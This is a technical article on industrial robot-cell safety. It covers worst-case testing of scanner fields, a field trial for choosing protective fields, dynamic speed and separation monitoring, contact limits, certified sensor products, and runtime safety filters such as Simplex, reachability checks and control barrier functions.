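|---|---|---|
| The arm stops too late | Heavy load, extended arm | 1, with the heaviest gripper and part and the arm fully extended |
| The part reaches too far towards the operator | Long gripper, long part, close fixture | 1, with the longest gripper and part at the closest fixture |
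| The gripper drops the part | Heavy or slippery part | 4, each gripper with the part it holds least securely |
| The arm traps a hand | Narrow gap | 3, each layout with the bulkiest gripper |
| The fixture blocks the scanner's view | Large or badly placed fixture | 3, one in each layout |

This reduces the work to 12 tests, although the integrator still has to assess other hazards, such as sharp edges. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the payload includes the gripper and the workpiece, so the heaviest load combines the heaviest gripper with the heaviest part. If that gripper can't hold that part, the technician can attach a test weight instead. The result will be slightly too cautious, but it will cover every real combination.

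Testing only the worst case is sound if the hazard never decreases as the quantity increases. If more weight, more length and more speed each make the arm harder to stop, a single test with the highest values covers everything below them. If the integrator knows that the hazard either only rises or only falls as each quantity increases, but not which, the worst case must be at some combination of highest and lowest values. With three quantities, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such combinations to test.

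Neither method works if the worst case lies between the extremes. A part of medium length might vibrate at the frequency of the arm's movements and slip out of the gripper, while shorter and longer parts stay in place. Tests at a few intermediate values can disprove the assumption that the worst case is at an extreme, but to prove it, the integrator needs a physical reason or data from the robot maker.

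Layouts can't be ranked from lowest to highest, so the integrator has to check each one. Parts can also be hard to rank, because a heavier part is harder to stop but not necessarily more dangerous to touch. ISO's Part 2 contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

After the tests, the integrator could use one field for all 60 combinations, but it would have to be large enough for the worst of them. In the earlier example, the heavier part needed a field of 2.02 m and the ordinary bracket only 1.32 m. Using two fields would reduce interruptions when the cell makes the bracket, provided that a safety-rated signal can distinguish the two parts.

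The fixture could have two switches that only the lighter part can press, with the scanner using the larger field if either signal is missing. A menu on an ordinary touchscreen wouldn't be enough, because one wrong selection would leave the field 0.70 m too short. Parts that the cell can't reliably distinguish have to share the larger field. The scanner model also limits the number of fields, since the S3000 stores 1, 4, 8 or up to 32 field sets depending on the version.

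The range of parts is more useful if the approval defines it by properties rather than part numbers. If it covers parts up to a certain weight and length, with rounded edges and a surface the gripper can hold, the factory can introduce a sixth part by checking it against these properties. If the part is too long, drawing a larger field isn't enough. Both SICK manuals state that whoever changes the scanner's configuration is responsible for maintaining the protective function, and that someone must check its effectiveness afterwards.

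### A field trial in two working cells

Testing a field in advance shows that it is safe, but not that it is the best one for production. In the Fraunhofer trial mentioned earlier, Bajrami and colleagues looked for the most productive field. After tests in a laboratory cell, they installed a depth camera in one working cell at each of two companies. Both cells already had a laser scanner with a protective field and a warning field.

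The software located 18 points on each person's body, followed the person from frame to frame and marked their position on a floor plan. It also classified people as working at the cell or just passing through. After several shifts, it compared a small number of fields that were possible in the layout. For each field, it used the distance formula to find the highest permitted speed, then replayed the recorded movements and counted how often the robot would have stopped. It recommended the field with the lowest cost:

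cost = c_s × λ + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom)

Here λ is the rate of stops, c_s is the time lost per stop, v is the permitted speed, v_nom is the robot's normal speed, and c_p weights the time lost by running more slowly. A large field increases the first term, while a small field increases the second.

Invented figures for the bracket cell show why a smaller field isn't always more productive. In this example, the arm moves at full speed for 20 seconds of each cycle, and every stop adds 10 seconds. In a busy location, the 1.32 m field causes six stops in ten cycles, the 1.15 m field causes one, and the 1 m field causes none. In a quiet location, the 1.32 m field causes one stop in ten cycles, and the other two cause none.

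| Field | Permitted speed | Lost to slower movement | Total loss, busy location | Total loss, quiet location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 m | 1.50 m/s | 0 s per cycle | 6.0 s per cycle | 1.0 s per cycle |
| 1.15 m | 1.26 m/s | 3.8 s per cycle | 4.8 s per cycle | 3.8 s per cycle |
| 1.00 m | 1.03 m/s | 9.1 s per cycle | 9.1 s per cycle | 9.1 s per cycle |

The middle field is best in the busy location, and the largest is best in the quiet one. The smallest is worst in both, although it causes no stops. The table uses actual travel times, which rise faster than the formula's second term when the robot slows down a lot. With c_p set to 20 seconds, the formula would give only 6.2 seconds for the 1 m field instead of 9.1, so it can make small fields look better than they are.

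For one Fraunhofer cell, the software proposed reducing the field from 1.744 to 1.435 m. With the bracket robot's braking, that would lower the permitted speed from about 2.05 to 1.66 m/s. The smaller field would therefore help only if the robot didn't need the higher speed, or if it avoided enough stops to make up for the lower speed.

The proposal had no direct effect on the robot. A safety engineer had to review it, update the risk assessment and put the new field through the usual acceptance tests. The engineer remained responsible for the result. The camera wasn't part of any safety function, so a mistake in its data could lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't disable the scanner. The companies allowed the installation only on this condition.

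The average productivity gain of 9% means that each part takes about 8% less time. Bajrami and colleagues contrast this with a study of zones recalculated online, which reported up to 26.5% less task time than a comparable method, but under idealised conditions. They describe their own results as indicative rather than statistically representative.

One reason for caution is that an average of 9% could mean 9% in each cell, or 18% in one and none in the other. The paper describes no comparison cell that kept its old field, so a change in staff or products could explain part of the gain. It is also unclear from the paper whether both cells used the proposed field throughout the test. Finally, companies that agree to such a trial may be those with unusually large fields.

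The replay assumes that people would take the same routes whatever the size of the field. SICK recommends marking the edge of the field on the floor, and people who know the line probably walk around it. If the factory moves the line closer to the robot, some of them will walk closer too. The smaller field could then cause more stops than the replay predicts.

The researchers couldn't persuade any companies beyond these two to take part. Firms worried about data protection, since the camera films employees at work. Even the two participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. In the survey of German integrators cited in the paper, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a running cell using such data. The researchers concluded that a 9% gain isn't enough on its own, and that the system would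 also have to help with something like documentation. Their caution seems right, because a faster cell doesn't increase a factory's output if the next machine can't keep up.

Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the best field at the planning stage, before there is an accepted safety concept to reopen. But they found that traffic differed noticeably between similar cells, and that nobody knows the traffic until the cell is running. Approving several fields at commissioning would solve this problem. The integrator could test the bracket cell's 1.32, 1.15 and 1 m fields, each with its own speed limit, and the factory could choose among them after watching the traffic for a few weeks. The researchers think mobile robots with arms might be a good place to start, because they already commonly switch between field sets as they move between workstations.

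## Zones recalculated while the robot moves

A control system can avoid the excess space in stored fields by recalculating the protective separation distance many times a second from the current positions of the people and the arm. This creates a dynamic safety zone and is the most elaborate form of speed and separation monitoring (SSM).

The approval fixes the rule that produces the zone, the sensors and computer that apply it, and the values the rule uses, such as the arm's stopping times and how fast people might approach. The zone's size and position may vary within the validated range, meaning the configurations and conditions shown to be safe before operation. The maker of the monitoring system is responsible for the rule and the hardware. The integrator is responsible for the values, the placement of the sensors and the finished cell. The factory is responsible for keeping the cell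 within the validated range.

### From sensor image to permitted speed

Vu, Denenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically determining workspace safe zones with speed and separation monitoring*, describe such a system in a patent for Veo Robotics, an American company that developed a product called FreeMove. In the bracket cell, the system would repeat these steps:

1. Several 3D sensors around the cell measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction.
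2. The computer divides the cell into small cubes, for example 5 cm wide, and marks each one as occupied, empty or unknown. Space hidden behind an object is unknown.
3. It removes the cubes that contain the arm, the bracket and fixed equipment.
4. It treats everything that remains, including unknown space, as a possible person.
5. It predicts how far the person and the arm could move before the arm comes to a standstill.
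6. It compares the gap with the required distance, and lets the arm continue, slows it or stops it.

FreeMove repeated the calculation 30 times a second, according to Wartenberg (2019), in *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration*.

Unknown space matters because a sensor can miss a person. Vu explains in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that infrared sensors don't always detect dark fabrics. A missing reflection could therefore mean either an empty space or an operator in a black jacket. The system counts a cube as empty only if a sensor detects something behind it, such as the floor. An undetected jacket then leaves unknown space, and the arm keeps its distance from it as it would from a person.

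The computer also has to recognise the arm, or it would mistake it for an object too close to the robot and stop the robot. It can take the joint angles from the robot controller, build a model of the arm and remove the matching cubes from the image. If the angles are wrong, part of the real arm remains in the image, and the computer treats it as a foreign object right next to the robot and stops the robot. The position signal therefore does not need a safety rating.

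Brackets are harder to recognise because they come and go. The system could compare each object with a stored model of the bracket, or accept only objects that enter at a particular place and then move exactly as the gripper does. It treats anything else as a person. Vu and colleagues tune the recognition to err towards mistaking brackets for hands, which only causes an unnecessary stop, because mistaking a hand for a bracket could injure someone. Once the system recognises a bracket, it treats the bracket as part of the arm and measures the gap from the bracket's tip.

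For the last step, the computer can turn the distance formula around and calculate the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) limits a robot's speed in this way. If the arm brakes at a constant rate a, and C now includes all the allowances for imperfect sensing, the result is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × t_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a × t_r − v_h

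With the earlier values for the bracket cell, this gives the following speeds.

| Gap between person and arm | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.32 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.20 m | 1.34 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 1.03 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.69 m/s |
| 0.57 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.46 m or less | 0 m/s |

With a fixed field of 1.32 m, the arm would stop for an operator 1 m away and stay stopped until they left. The dynamic zone lets it slow down instead, so a movement that normally takes 5 seconds takes about 7.3 seconds.

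A 3D system can also detect the operator's hands. With the allowance for a reaching arm, the scanner at shin height needed a field at least 2.1 m deep for the fast swing. If the sensors track the hand itself, an allowance of 0.3 m is plausible, but the calculation should then use the hand speed of 2 m/s instead of the walking speed. The resulting distance is about 1.48 m, 0.6 m less than with the scanner. For a cell like this one, better hand detection could save almost as much space as recalculating the zone.

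### How much time a dynamic zone saves

In 2019, Byner, Matthias and Ding proposed dynamic speed and separation monitoring (SSM), in which the robot adapts its speed to the relative motion of person and arm. Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) tried to minimize the zone around a small arm, and *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration* reports their results, which are the most quoted in this field.

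The software encloses the arm in four capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and the person in six. In each control cycle, it searches for the shortest time in which the motors can stop the arm without exceeding their torque limits. It then enlarges the arm's capsules by the resulting protective separation distance and checks whether they touch the person's. If it can't find a solution in time, it uses the longest stopping time.

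The researchers compared this method with an earlier dynamic one, which tried ten possible stopping times and chose the first that worked, and with a static zone based on ISO/TS 15066. They ran 100 simulations of each, in which a simulated person repeatedly walked through the arm's workspace at up to 1.6 m/s. They also reported a laboratory comparison involving a real arm and a real person.

| | New method | Earlier dynamic method | Static zone |
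|---|---|---|---|
| Average stopping time, simulated | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | 0.40 s |
| Average radius of the zones, simulated | 0.28–0.30 m | 0.31–0.38 m | 1.58 m |
| Average number of stops, simulated | 5.9 | 10.0 | 3 |
| Average task time, simulated (10 s without stops) | 12.1 s | 13.1 s | 29.2 s |
| Task time in the laboratory (30 s without stops) | 37.8 s | 51.5 s | 96.3 s |

In the laboratory, the new method took 26.5% less time than the earlier dynamic method and 60.8% less than the static zone. These well-known figures come from a single example test. In the simulations, the new method took only 8% less time than the earlier dynamic one, which is probably the better estimate of that difference. The time saved over the static zone was nearly the same in the simulations, at 59%.

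That advantage depends heavily on the test setup, though. The arm could reach 0.855 m, while the static zone extended 1.58 m, so the arm could move only while the person was on the far side of their route. Few factory workers walk around a robot continuously, and if people are close enough to interrupt the arm for only a tenth of the shift, removing every interruption would save about 10% of the shift, plus restart time.

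The simulations also assumed a reaction time of 5 milliseconds. The laboratory's depth camera produces a new image only every 11 milliseconds at its fastest setting, and software must then process the image to detect a person. With the bracket cell's reaction time of 100 milliseconds, a person could walk another 15 cm before the arm began to brake, which would increase a 0.30 m zone by half. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that methods based on predicting every reachable position let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away. These methods also require continuous measurement of the person's position.

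The evidence from factories is more modest. When Kim and colleagues replayed data from the motor factory, recalculating the zone saved about 10% of total production time compared with a fixed zone. Bajrami and colleagues measured a similar gain of 9% after choosing a better fixed field, although the two figures come from different cells and kinds of test. A factory with a badly sized field may get much of the benefit by resizing it, without a dynamic system.

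Bajrami and colleagues also explain that dynamic zones are hard to add to a running cell because the software needs a detailed model of how the arm moves and access to its controller, which robot makers often keep closed. Scalera and colleagues assumed they knew the arm's dynamics well. Changing the gripper or the part also changes those dynamics.

### Allowing contact at low speed

SSM alone stops the bracket robot when the operator is 0.46 m away. If contact at low speed would be harmless, the arm could keep moving slowly instead. This combines SSM with power and force limiting (PFL). Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) worked towards a unified treatment of the two in *Safe physical HRI*. At any distance, the arm may move at the highest speed from which it can stop before contact or the highest speed at which contact stays below the permitted force, whichever is greater.

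The second speed depends on the part of the body. If the body region acts like a spring with stiffness k, a collision at speed v between an arm of effective mass m_r and a body part of effective mass m_h stays below the force F_max as long as:

v ≤ F_max × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

For the back of the hand, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, an effective mass of 5.6 kg and force limits of 140 and 280 newtons. The higher limit applies to a hand that can recoil. An arm with an effective mass of 20 kg may touch such a hand at up to 0.49 m/s. A pinned hand can't recoil, so the lower limit applies and the fixture's mass effectively adds to the hand's. Together, these changes reduce the same arm's permitted speed to about 0.11 m/s.

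In the open part of the cell, the arm could therefore continue at 0.49 m/s when the operator comes closer than 0.69 m. It would have to slow down much more near the fixture, where it could trap a hand. However, the calculation covers only force, not the pressure from a raw bracket's sharp edges. The combination might be useful after brushing, when the arm carries a smooth bracket to the conveyor, but only if the gripper is also harmless to touch.

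Fraunhofer IFF (2026), a German research institute in Magdeburg, has tested a combination of this kind in RoboSAPIENS, an EU project on robots that adapt their own behaviour. The robot works fast while nobody is near, and slows down according to which part of the body it approaches. According to All About Industries, a camera system represents the person as a 3D skeleton and distinguishes the hand, upper arm and head. Near a hand, the robot slows until a collision wouldn't be painful, and near a head it slows much more. The system also checks for nearby fixed structures that the robot could trap the person against.

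Telling body parts apart is harder than detecting whether anything is there. If the software mistakes a head for a hand, it lets the robot move too fast, even though it has correctly detected a person. A cautious system would use the strictest limit whenever it was unsure, but would lose some of the extra speed. Fraunhofer IFF calls its findings promising and plans further validation with industrial partners. Its announcement gives no cycle times or performance level, so it is too early to say how much production time the method saves or whether the camera system could serve as a safety function.

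### Certified products

Outside bodies have already certified several products for dynamic zones, or for parts of the chain that such a zone needs.

| Product | Certifier | Standard and result | What the certifier assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo FreeMove | TÜV Rheinland | ISO 13849: PL d, Category 3 | A complete monitoring system for dynamic SSM |
| Sonair ADAR One | exida Ireland | IEC 61508 and ISO 13849: SIL 2, PL d | A 3D ultrasonic sensor |
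| Mantis MR-1 | SGS Fimko | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1: PL d | A robot arm with built-in proximity detection |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | UL | UL 1740, with validation to ISO 13849: PL d, Category 3 | A monitoring system for existing robot arms |

FreeMove received its certificate in April 2021. *Veo Robotics Announces ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove, Available Now* (2021) describes it as the only certified system for dynamic 3D SSM then on the market. Each sensor contained two imagers that observed the same scene. According to The Robot Report, two computing channels processed the data separately, and a safety processor compared their results. This redundancy allows a system with millions of measurements to meet Category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg, in *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®*, add that their algorithms,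 unlike machine learning, can be shown to fall back on a safe conclusion when the data are ambiguous.

The certificate wasn't enough for Veo to build a lasting business. The warehouse automation company Symbotic (2024) bought almost all of Veo's assets for $8.7 million, in a deal that closed on 19 July 2024. Veo had raised $57 million (Crowe, 2024, *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*). Symbotic announced that it would build FreeMove into its own warehouse systems and mentioned no plans to sell it to other factories. The low price doesn't show that the technology failed, since a sound product can sell too slowly. But a factory that relies on a small supplier should ask who will provide spare sensors and software corrections over the usual 20-year service life.

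Sonair's product is only a sensor. It detects objects from ultrasound echoes, so it works in darkness and glare, and the company says it detects people at all heights. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* gives its probability of dangerous failure as below one in a million per hour, which is the upper limit of PL d. If the true figure were close to that limit, the sensor would leave almost no room for dangerous failures in the controller and the robot's stop function, so the integrator needs the exact value. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, acknowledges that the integrator and the local authority have the final say over each installation.

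Mantis has built the detection into the arm. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) reports 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d, a reach of 900 mm and a top speed of 10 m/s. The distance formula still applies, despite Mantis's claim that the arm removes the usual compromise between safety and speed. At 10 m/s, the arm would travel a metre, more than its own reach, in a tenth of a second, so it can run fast when nobody is near but has to slow down when somebody is. The certificate is for Part 1 of ISO 10218, so it doesn't cover the gripper, parts or surroundings.

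The SR-1 is the closest of the newer products to FreeMove, because it adds 3D sensors and a control system to a robot the factory already owns. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) gives its PFH as 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. Although the SR-1 is more complicated than the scanner, using it to replace the scanner and the safety controller in the bracket cell would make the cell only slightly less reliable on this measure. If the robot's stop function kept its PFH of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, the total would be 3.73 × 10⁻⁷, which is still PL d, and the average time between dangerous failures would fall from 380 years to about 306.

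The benefits are harder to judge. In the University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics*, Sensory Robotics' chief operating officer says that a safety interruption in a traditional cell can take up to 10 minutes. That may be true where someone has to restart the whole line, but a robot that restarts automatically when the field is clear loses only seconds. The university, which supports the company, concludes that "the fence line is safe to come down". The certificate doesn't justify removing the fence from every cell, because it can't cover the hazards of a particular gripper, part or process.

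### Shadows, delays and flying parts

Vu and colleagues concede that any realistic arrangement of sensors will often leave part of a busy cell out of view. In the bracket cell, the arm and the operator both block the sensors' view, and the hidden areas shift as they move. Treating all hidden space as occupied is safe, but the arm might then stop because of space that it is itself hiding from the sensors.

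The system can avoid some of these stops by recording which areas were recently empty. If the arm hides an empty corner for 0.2 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s can get at most 0.32 m into it, so the rest must still be empty. The patent's method therefore treats hidden space as possibly occupied only as far as a person could have moved from an entrance or from the position of a detected person. But if a space behind the fixture is permanently hidden, the system must eventually treat all of it as occupied. The integrator then has to add a sensor, move the fixture or block access with a panel.

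Even rare recognition errors can cause frequent stops. At 30 calculations a second, the system makes about 1.7 million calculations in two eight-hour shifts. If one in a million wrongly detects a person, the robot stops unnecessarily about twice a day. Vu and colleagues suggest ignoring groups of occupied cubes that are too small to contain a person. The integrator should check this filter carefully, because if the robot arm hides all of a person except a hand, the hand may fill only a few cubes.

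Delays reduce the benefit of a dynamic zone too. In *How Snappy Is Your Robot?*, Moel (2020) names the controller's response time as one of two properties that determine how closely people can work with the robot. The quality of the stopping data also matters, and robot makers needn't publish stopping times for speeds below 33% of the maximum. Wartenberg found that the stopping time in one maker's data seemed to approach 400 milliseconds as the speed approached zero. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the system must keep people at least that far from an arm that is barely moving.

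The same problem would remove much of the benefit in the bracket cell. With the stopping times assumed so far, slow brushing needs about 0.75 m less space than the fast swing. If the robot maker specified a stopping time of 400 milliseconds for both, the difference would shrink to about 0.34 m. Better measurements of how quickly the arm stops at low speed could therefore save more space than a better camera.

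The sensors must also stay where the integrator put them. If a forklift knocks one out of position, the computer will miscalculate where people are in the cell. The patented system therefore continually compares the fixed equipment in view with a stored image and stops the robot if they no longer match. During installation, it can also check whether the sensors cover every approach and suggest better positions.

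Validating a moving zone takes more thought than validating a fixed field, whose edge a technician can walk along with a test object. One option is COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol that uses a high-speed camera to check whether a robot with 3D laser sensors keeps its distance. It covers one hazardous situation at a time and requires a finished risk assessment, so the integrator still has to find the worst combinations of arm position, speed and hidden space. Operators also can't see the edge of a moving zone. *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, by Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, mentions an earlier system by Vogel and colleagues that used projected light to show the current safe space.

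No version of SSM stops a flying part. Vu says in Automation World that the method assumes a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. The brush in the bracket cell doesn't fit this assumption, because it may keep turning after the arm has stopped. If the brush is 20 cm wide and turns 1,500 times a minute, its rim moves at almost 16 m/s. A bracket that catches on it could fly several metres, far beyond any zone calculated from the arm's speed. The factory could remove the fence around the arm, but it would still need a solid guard around the brush.

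### The six changes with a dynamic zone

The table returns to the six changes to the bracket cell, now with a dynamic zone instead of the scanner's fixed field.

| Change | What the system adjusts by itself | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| New path inside existing limits | The zone follows the arm's new position and speed | Places where the arm could trap someone, and new shadows |
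| Heavier part | Nothing, unless it has the correct stopping data | Stopping times, grip and supports |
| Sharper gripper | Nothing that relates to sharpness | Injuries during maintenance, contact limits, and the stored model of the gripper |
| Fixture 30 cm closer to the operator | The zone moves with the arm | Hidden space, gaps, and the stored image of the cell |
| Smaller protective field | The zone shrinks when the arm is slow | Any change to the assumed human speed, reaction time or allowances |
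| Added mobile robot | The arm treats it as a person and stops | How to recognise it safely, and whether it could crush someone |

Dynamic zones help most with the new path and the moved fixture. The system measures from the arm, so nobody has to draw a new boundary when the fixture moves. But the system might not start, because the fixture no longer matches the stored image. A technician would then have to record a new image and check for hidden spaces, which is less work than recalculating the field but still requires someone who understands the system.

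If the heavier part halves the arm's deceleration but the computer still uses the old value, the distance calculated for the dynamic zone is 0.70 m too short, as with the fixed field. The integrator can prevent this by always using the stopping times for the heaviest permitted part, but this makes the zone larger than necessary for light parts. Otherwise, the cell needs a safety-rated input to the computer that identifies the part the arm is carrying.

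If the system recognises brackets by comparing them with a stored model, it will treat the longer, unfamiliar bracket as a possible person and stop. This is safe, but the factory can't produce anything until someone has added the new model and tested it. An integrator could avoid this by validating a rule that accepts any object that moves with the gripper, up to a maximum length.

The formula for the zone uses speeds, times and distances, so it does not account for hazards that a new gripper introduces, such as a sharp finger, a hot surface or a grip that might fail. If the integrator has also allowed slow contact, the new gripper could make a previously harmless speed dangerous even while the zone, the sensors and the computer all work as certified.

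## Certified limits around an adaptive controller

The scanner in the bracket cell stops the arm regardless of the production program's commands. Engineers can extend this arrangement to a controller that keeps changing after the approval, such as one that learns from examples how to pick up brackets lying at odd angles. The adaptive controller proposes each motion. A safety filter, a small program that doesn't change, checks the motion and alters or blocks it if it isn't safe.

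The approval fixes the filter, its model of the robot, the sensors it relies on and the fallback, which is usually a stop. The adaptive controller and the motions it proposes may vary. The filter's maker is responsible for its logic, and the integrator must show that the model and limits suit the cell. The factory must keep the cell within the validated range.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such filters, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have tended to arrive years or decades after the controllers themselves. A separately designed filter lets engineers use a new controller sooner. *SHARP* (2021) shows that if the fallback can always keep the system within a set of safe states, then a filter that switches to the fallback whenever the next command would take the system out of that set also keeps it there. This holds for any main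 controller, including an adaptive one that is badly trained or broken, but the proof depends on assumptions about the robot, the people and the sensors.

### Switching to a simple controller

The oldest version of this idea is the Simplex architecture. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that has not been shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

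The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. If the bracket robot moves at 1.5 m/s towards a fence post, it needs about 0.38 m to stop, given the reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² assumed earlier. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap is smaller than that.

For more complicated motions, engineers have to work out the region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to recover. If they overestimate it, the monitor may switch to the safe controller too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor interrupts the better controller unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces these unnecessary interruptions by analysing several safe controllers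 in advance and combining the results to suit the current conditions. The researchers tested it on a mobile robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitation. The robot stayed within its safe limits even when they injected faults.

The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case, which is the relevant figure for a safety function, was 4.13 milliseconds, less than 10% of the time available. But the test covered only how far the robot strayed from its path, which is an easier problem than handling a person walking towards an arm.

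The fallback may have to do more than stop the arm. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) studied a spot-welding cell at a British company, where two sensors triggered an emergency stop if someone came too close. They developed a method for generating a safety controller with more graded responses. When the operator is in the safeguarded area, the controller switches off the active welder. It also stops the arm if the operator is close to the welder, and otherwise lets the arm continue under speed and separation monitoring (SSM). The bracket cell would need something similar for its brush.

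Gleirscher and Calinescu verified their controller against a model of the cell. The model can include a range finder that fails to detect the operator. They consider it a key challenge to show that such controllers are correct under reasonably weak assumptions, meaning ones likely to hold in a real factory.

### Checking that a stop remains available

A reachability check calculates everywhere that the arm and the person could be during the next moments. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, use it to contain a controller that learns by trial and error. In each control cycle, the filter works as follows:

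1. It takes the next short step of the proposed motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through and every place the person could reach before the arm stops.
3. If the two don't overlap, the arm executes the step, and the filter keeps the braking manoeuvre in reserve.
4. If they do overlap, the arm executes the braking manoeuvre that the filter verified in the previous cycle.

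If the arm starts from a standstill, it therefore always has a verified stop available. The filter only has to check whether the arm can take one more step and still stop, not whether the whole task is safe.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* extends this method to permit contact below certain energy limits. Its filter, SARA shield, also checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a fixed object or between two of its own links, where stricter limits apply.

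The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated a robot working in the same space. They measured how much of its path the robot completed compared with a robot that never slowed down.

| Method | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed stop zone | 6.8% |
| Reachability check that prevents all contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
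| SARA shield | 92.6% |

A live test with a real arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the version that prevents contact. Permitting contact accounts for the rise from 59% to 82%, and distinguishing free contact from trapping accounts for the last ten percentage points. Results in a cell where contact is unacceptable, such as one with raw brackets, should therefore be closer to the second row. As in the tests by Scalera and colleagues, people stayed near the robot nearly all the time, which makes a fixed zone look unusually bad.

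### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula, h(x), that turns the state of the cell, x, into a single number. The state can include the positions and speeds of the arm and the person. The safe set consists of all states in which h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the cell in this set, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it gets closer to zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

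For a simple example, suppose the arm moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and the gap d must stay at or above 0.3 m. We can then use h = d − 0.3. If the arm approaches at speed v, the gap shrinks at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s |
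| 1.05 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0 | 0 |

If the adaptive controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the filter passes the command unchanged until the gap shrinks to 1.05 m, then reduces the speed. h then halves about every 0.35 seconds, so the arm approaches the 0.3 m limit without crossing it. With several joints, the filter selects the permitted command that differs least from the proposed one, which may move the arm sideways instead of slowing it.

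A larger α lets the arm keep its speed for longer. With α = 4, the arm could continue at 1.5 m/s until the gap was about 0.68 m. To stay within the limit after that, it would have to brake at α × v, or 6 m/s². The bracket robot can brake at only 5 m/s², so it would exceed the limit even if the limit were calculated correctly.

If a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks at v + 1.6, so with α = 2 the limit becomes v ≤ 2h − 1.6. The arm may approach at up to 0.4 m/s when the gap is 1.3 m, but must stop by 1.1 m. At 0.8 m, it must back away at 0.6 m/s or more. If there is a fence behind the arm, no command can both satisfy the barrier condition and avoid the fence.

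Jäger and colleagues list this lack of a permitted command among the main weaknesses of barrier functions. They also warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch the filter's corrections on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the drives. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated robot with limited motor power remains an open problem. Reachability checks avoid some of these difficulties, but they need more computing time and may intervene too early because they overestimate where the robot could go.

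### A barrier function based on human acceleration

Federico Parma and three colleagues developed a barrier function that accounts for the robot's limited braking. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (June 2026), they define the function h as d_min − C, where d_min is the smallest gap they predict while the arm stops, and C is a 0.25 m margin. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, and assumes the acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped. Someone who is slowing down therefore restricts the arm less than someone who is speeding up.

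The researchers built this condition into two controllers:

- Method I follows the planned motion as closely as the barrier condition allows. It may leave the planned path to avoid the person, and nothing limits how far.
- Method II can also slow its progress along the path, and it may leave the path only within a set distance, which the researchers call a tube. If no command satisfies all the conditions, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

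They compared both methods, on a UR10e arm and in simulation, with their own implementation of the classical speed limit described earlier, which they call a standard industrial SSM module. The simulated arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a recorded person.

| | Method I | Method II | Classical SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed in simulation | 994 | 789 | 41 |
| Planned points reached in simulation | 62.91% | 92.91% | 100% |
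| Mean path error in simulation | 3.84 cm | 1.43 cm | Not compared |
| Mean path error on the real arm | 2.32 cm | 1.13 cm | Not compared |

The widely quoted 63% cut in mean trajectory error, from 3.84 to 1.43 cm, compares Method II with Method I in simulation. It isn't an improvement over industrial SSM, which never leaves its path. On the real arm the cut was 51%, and neither figure measures how safe the methods are.

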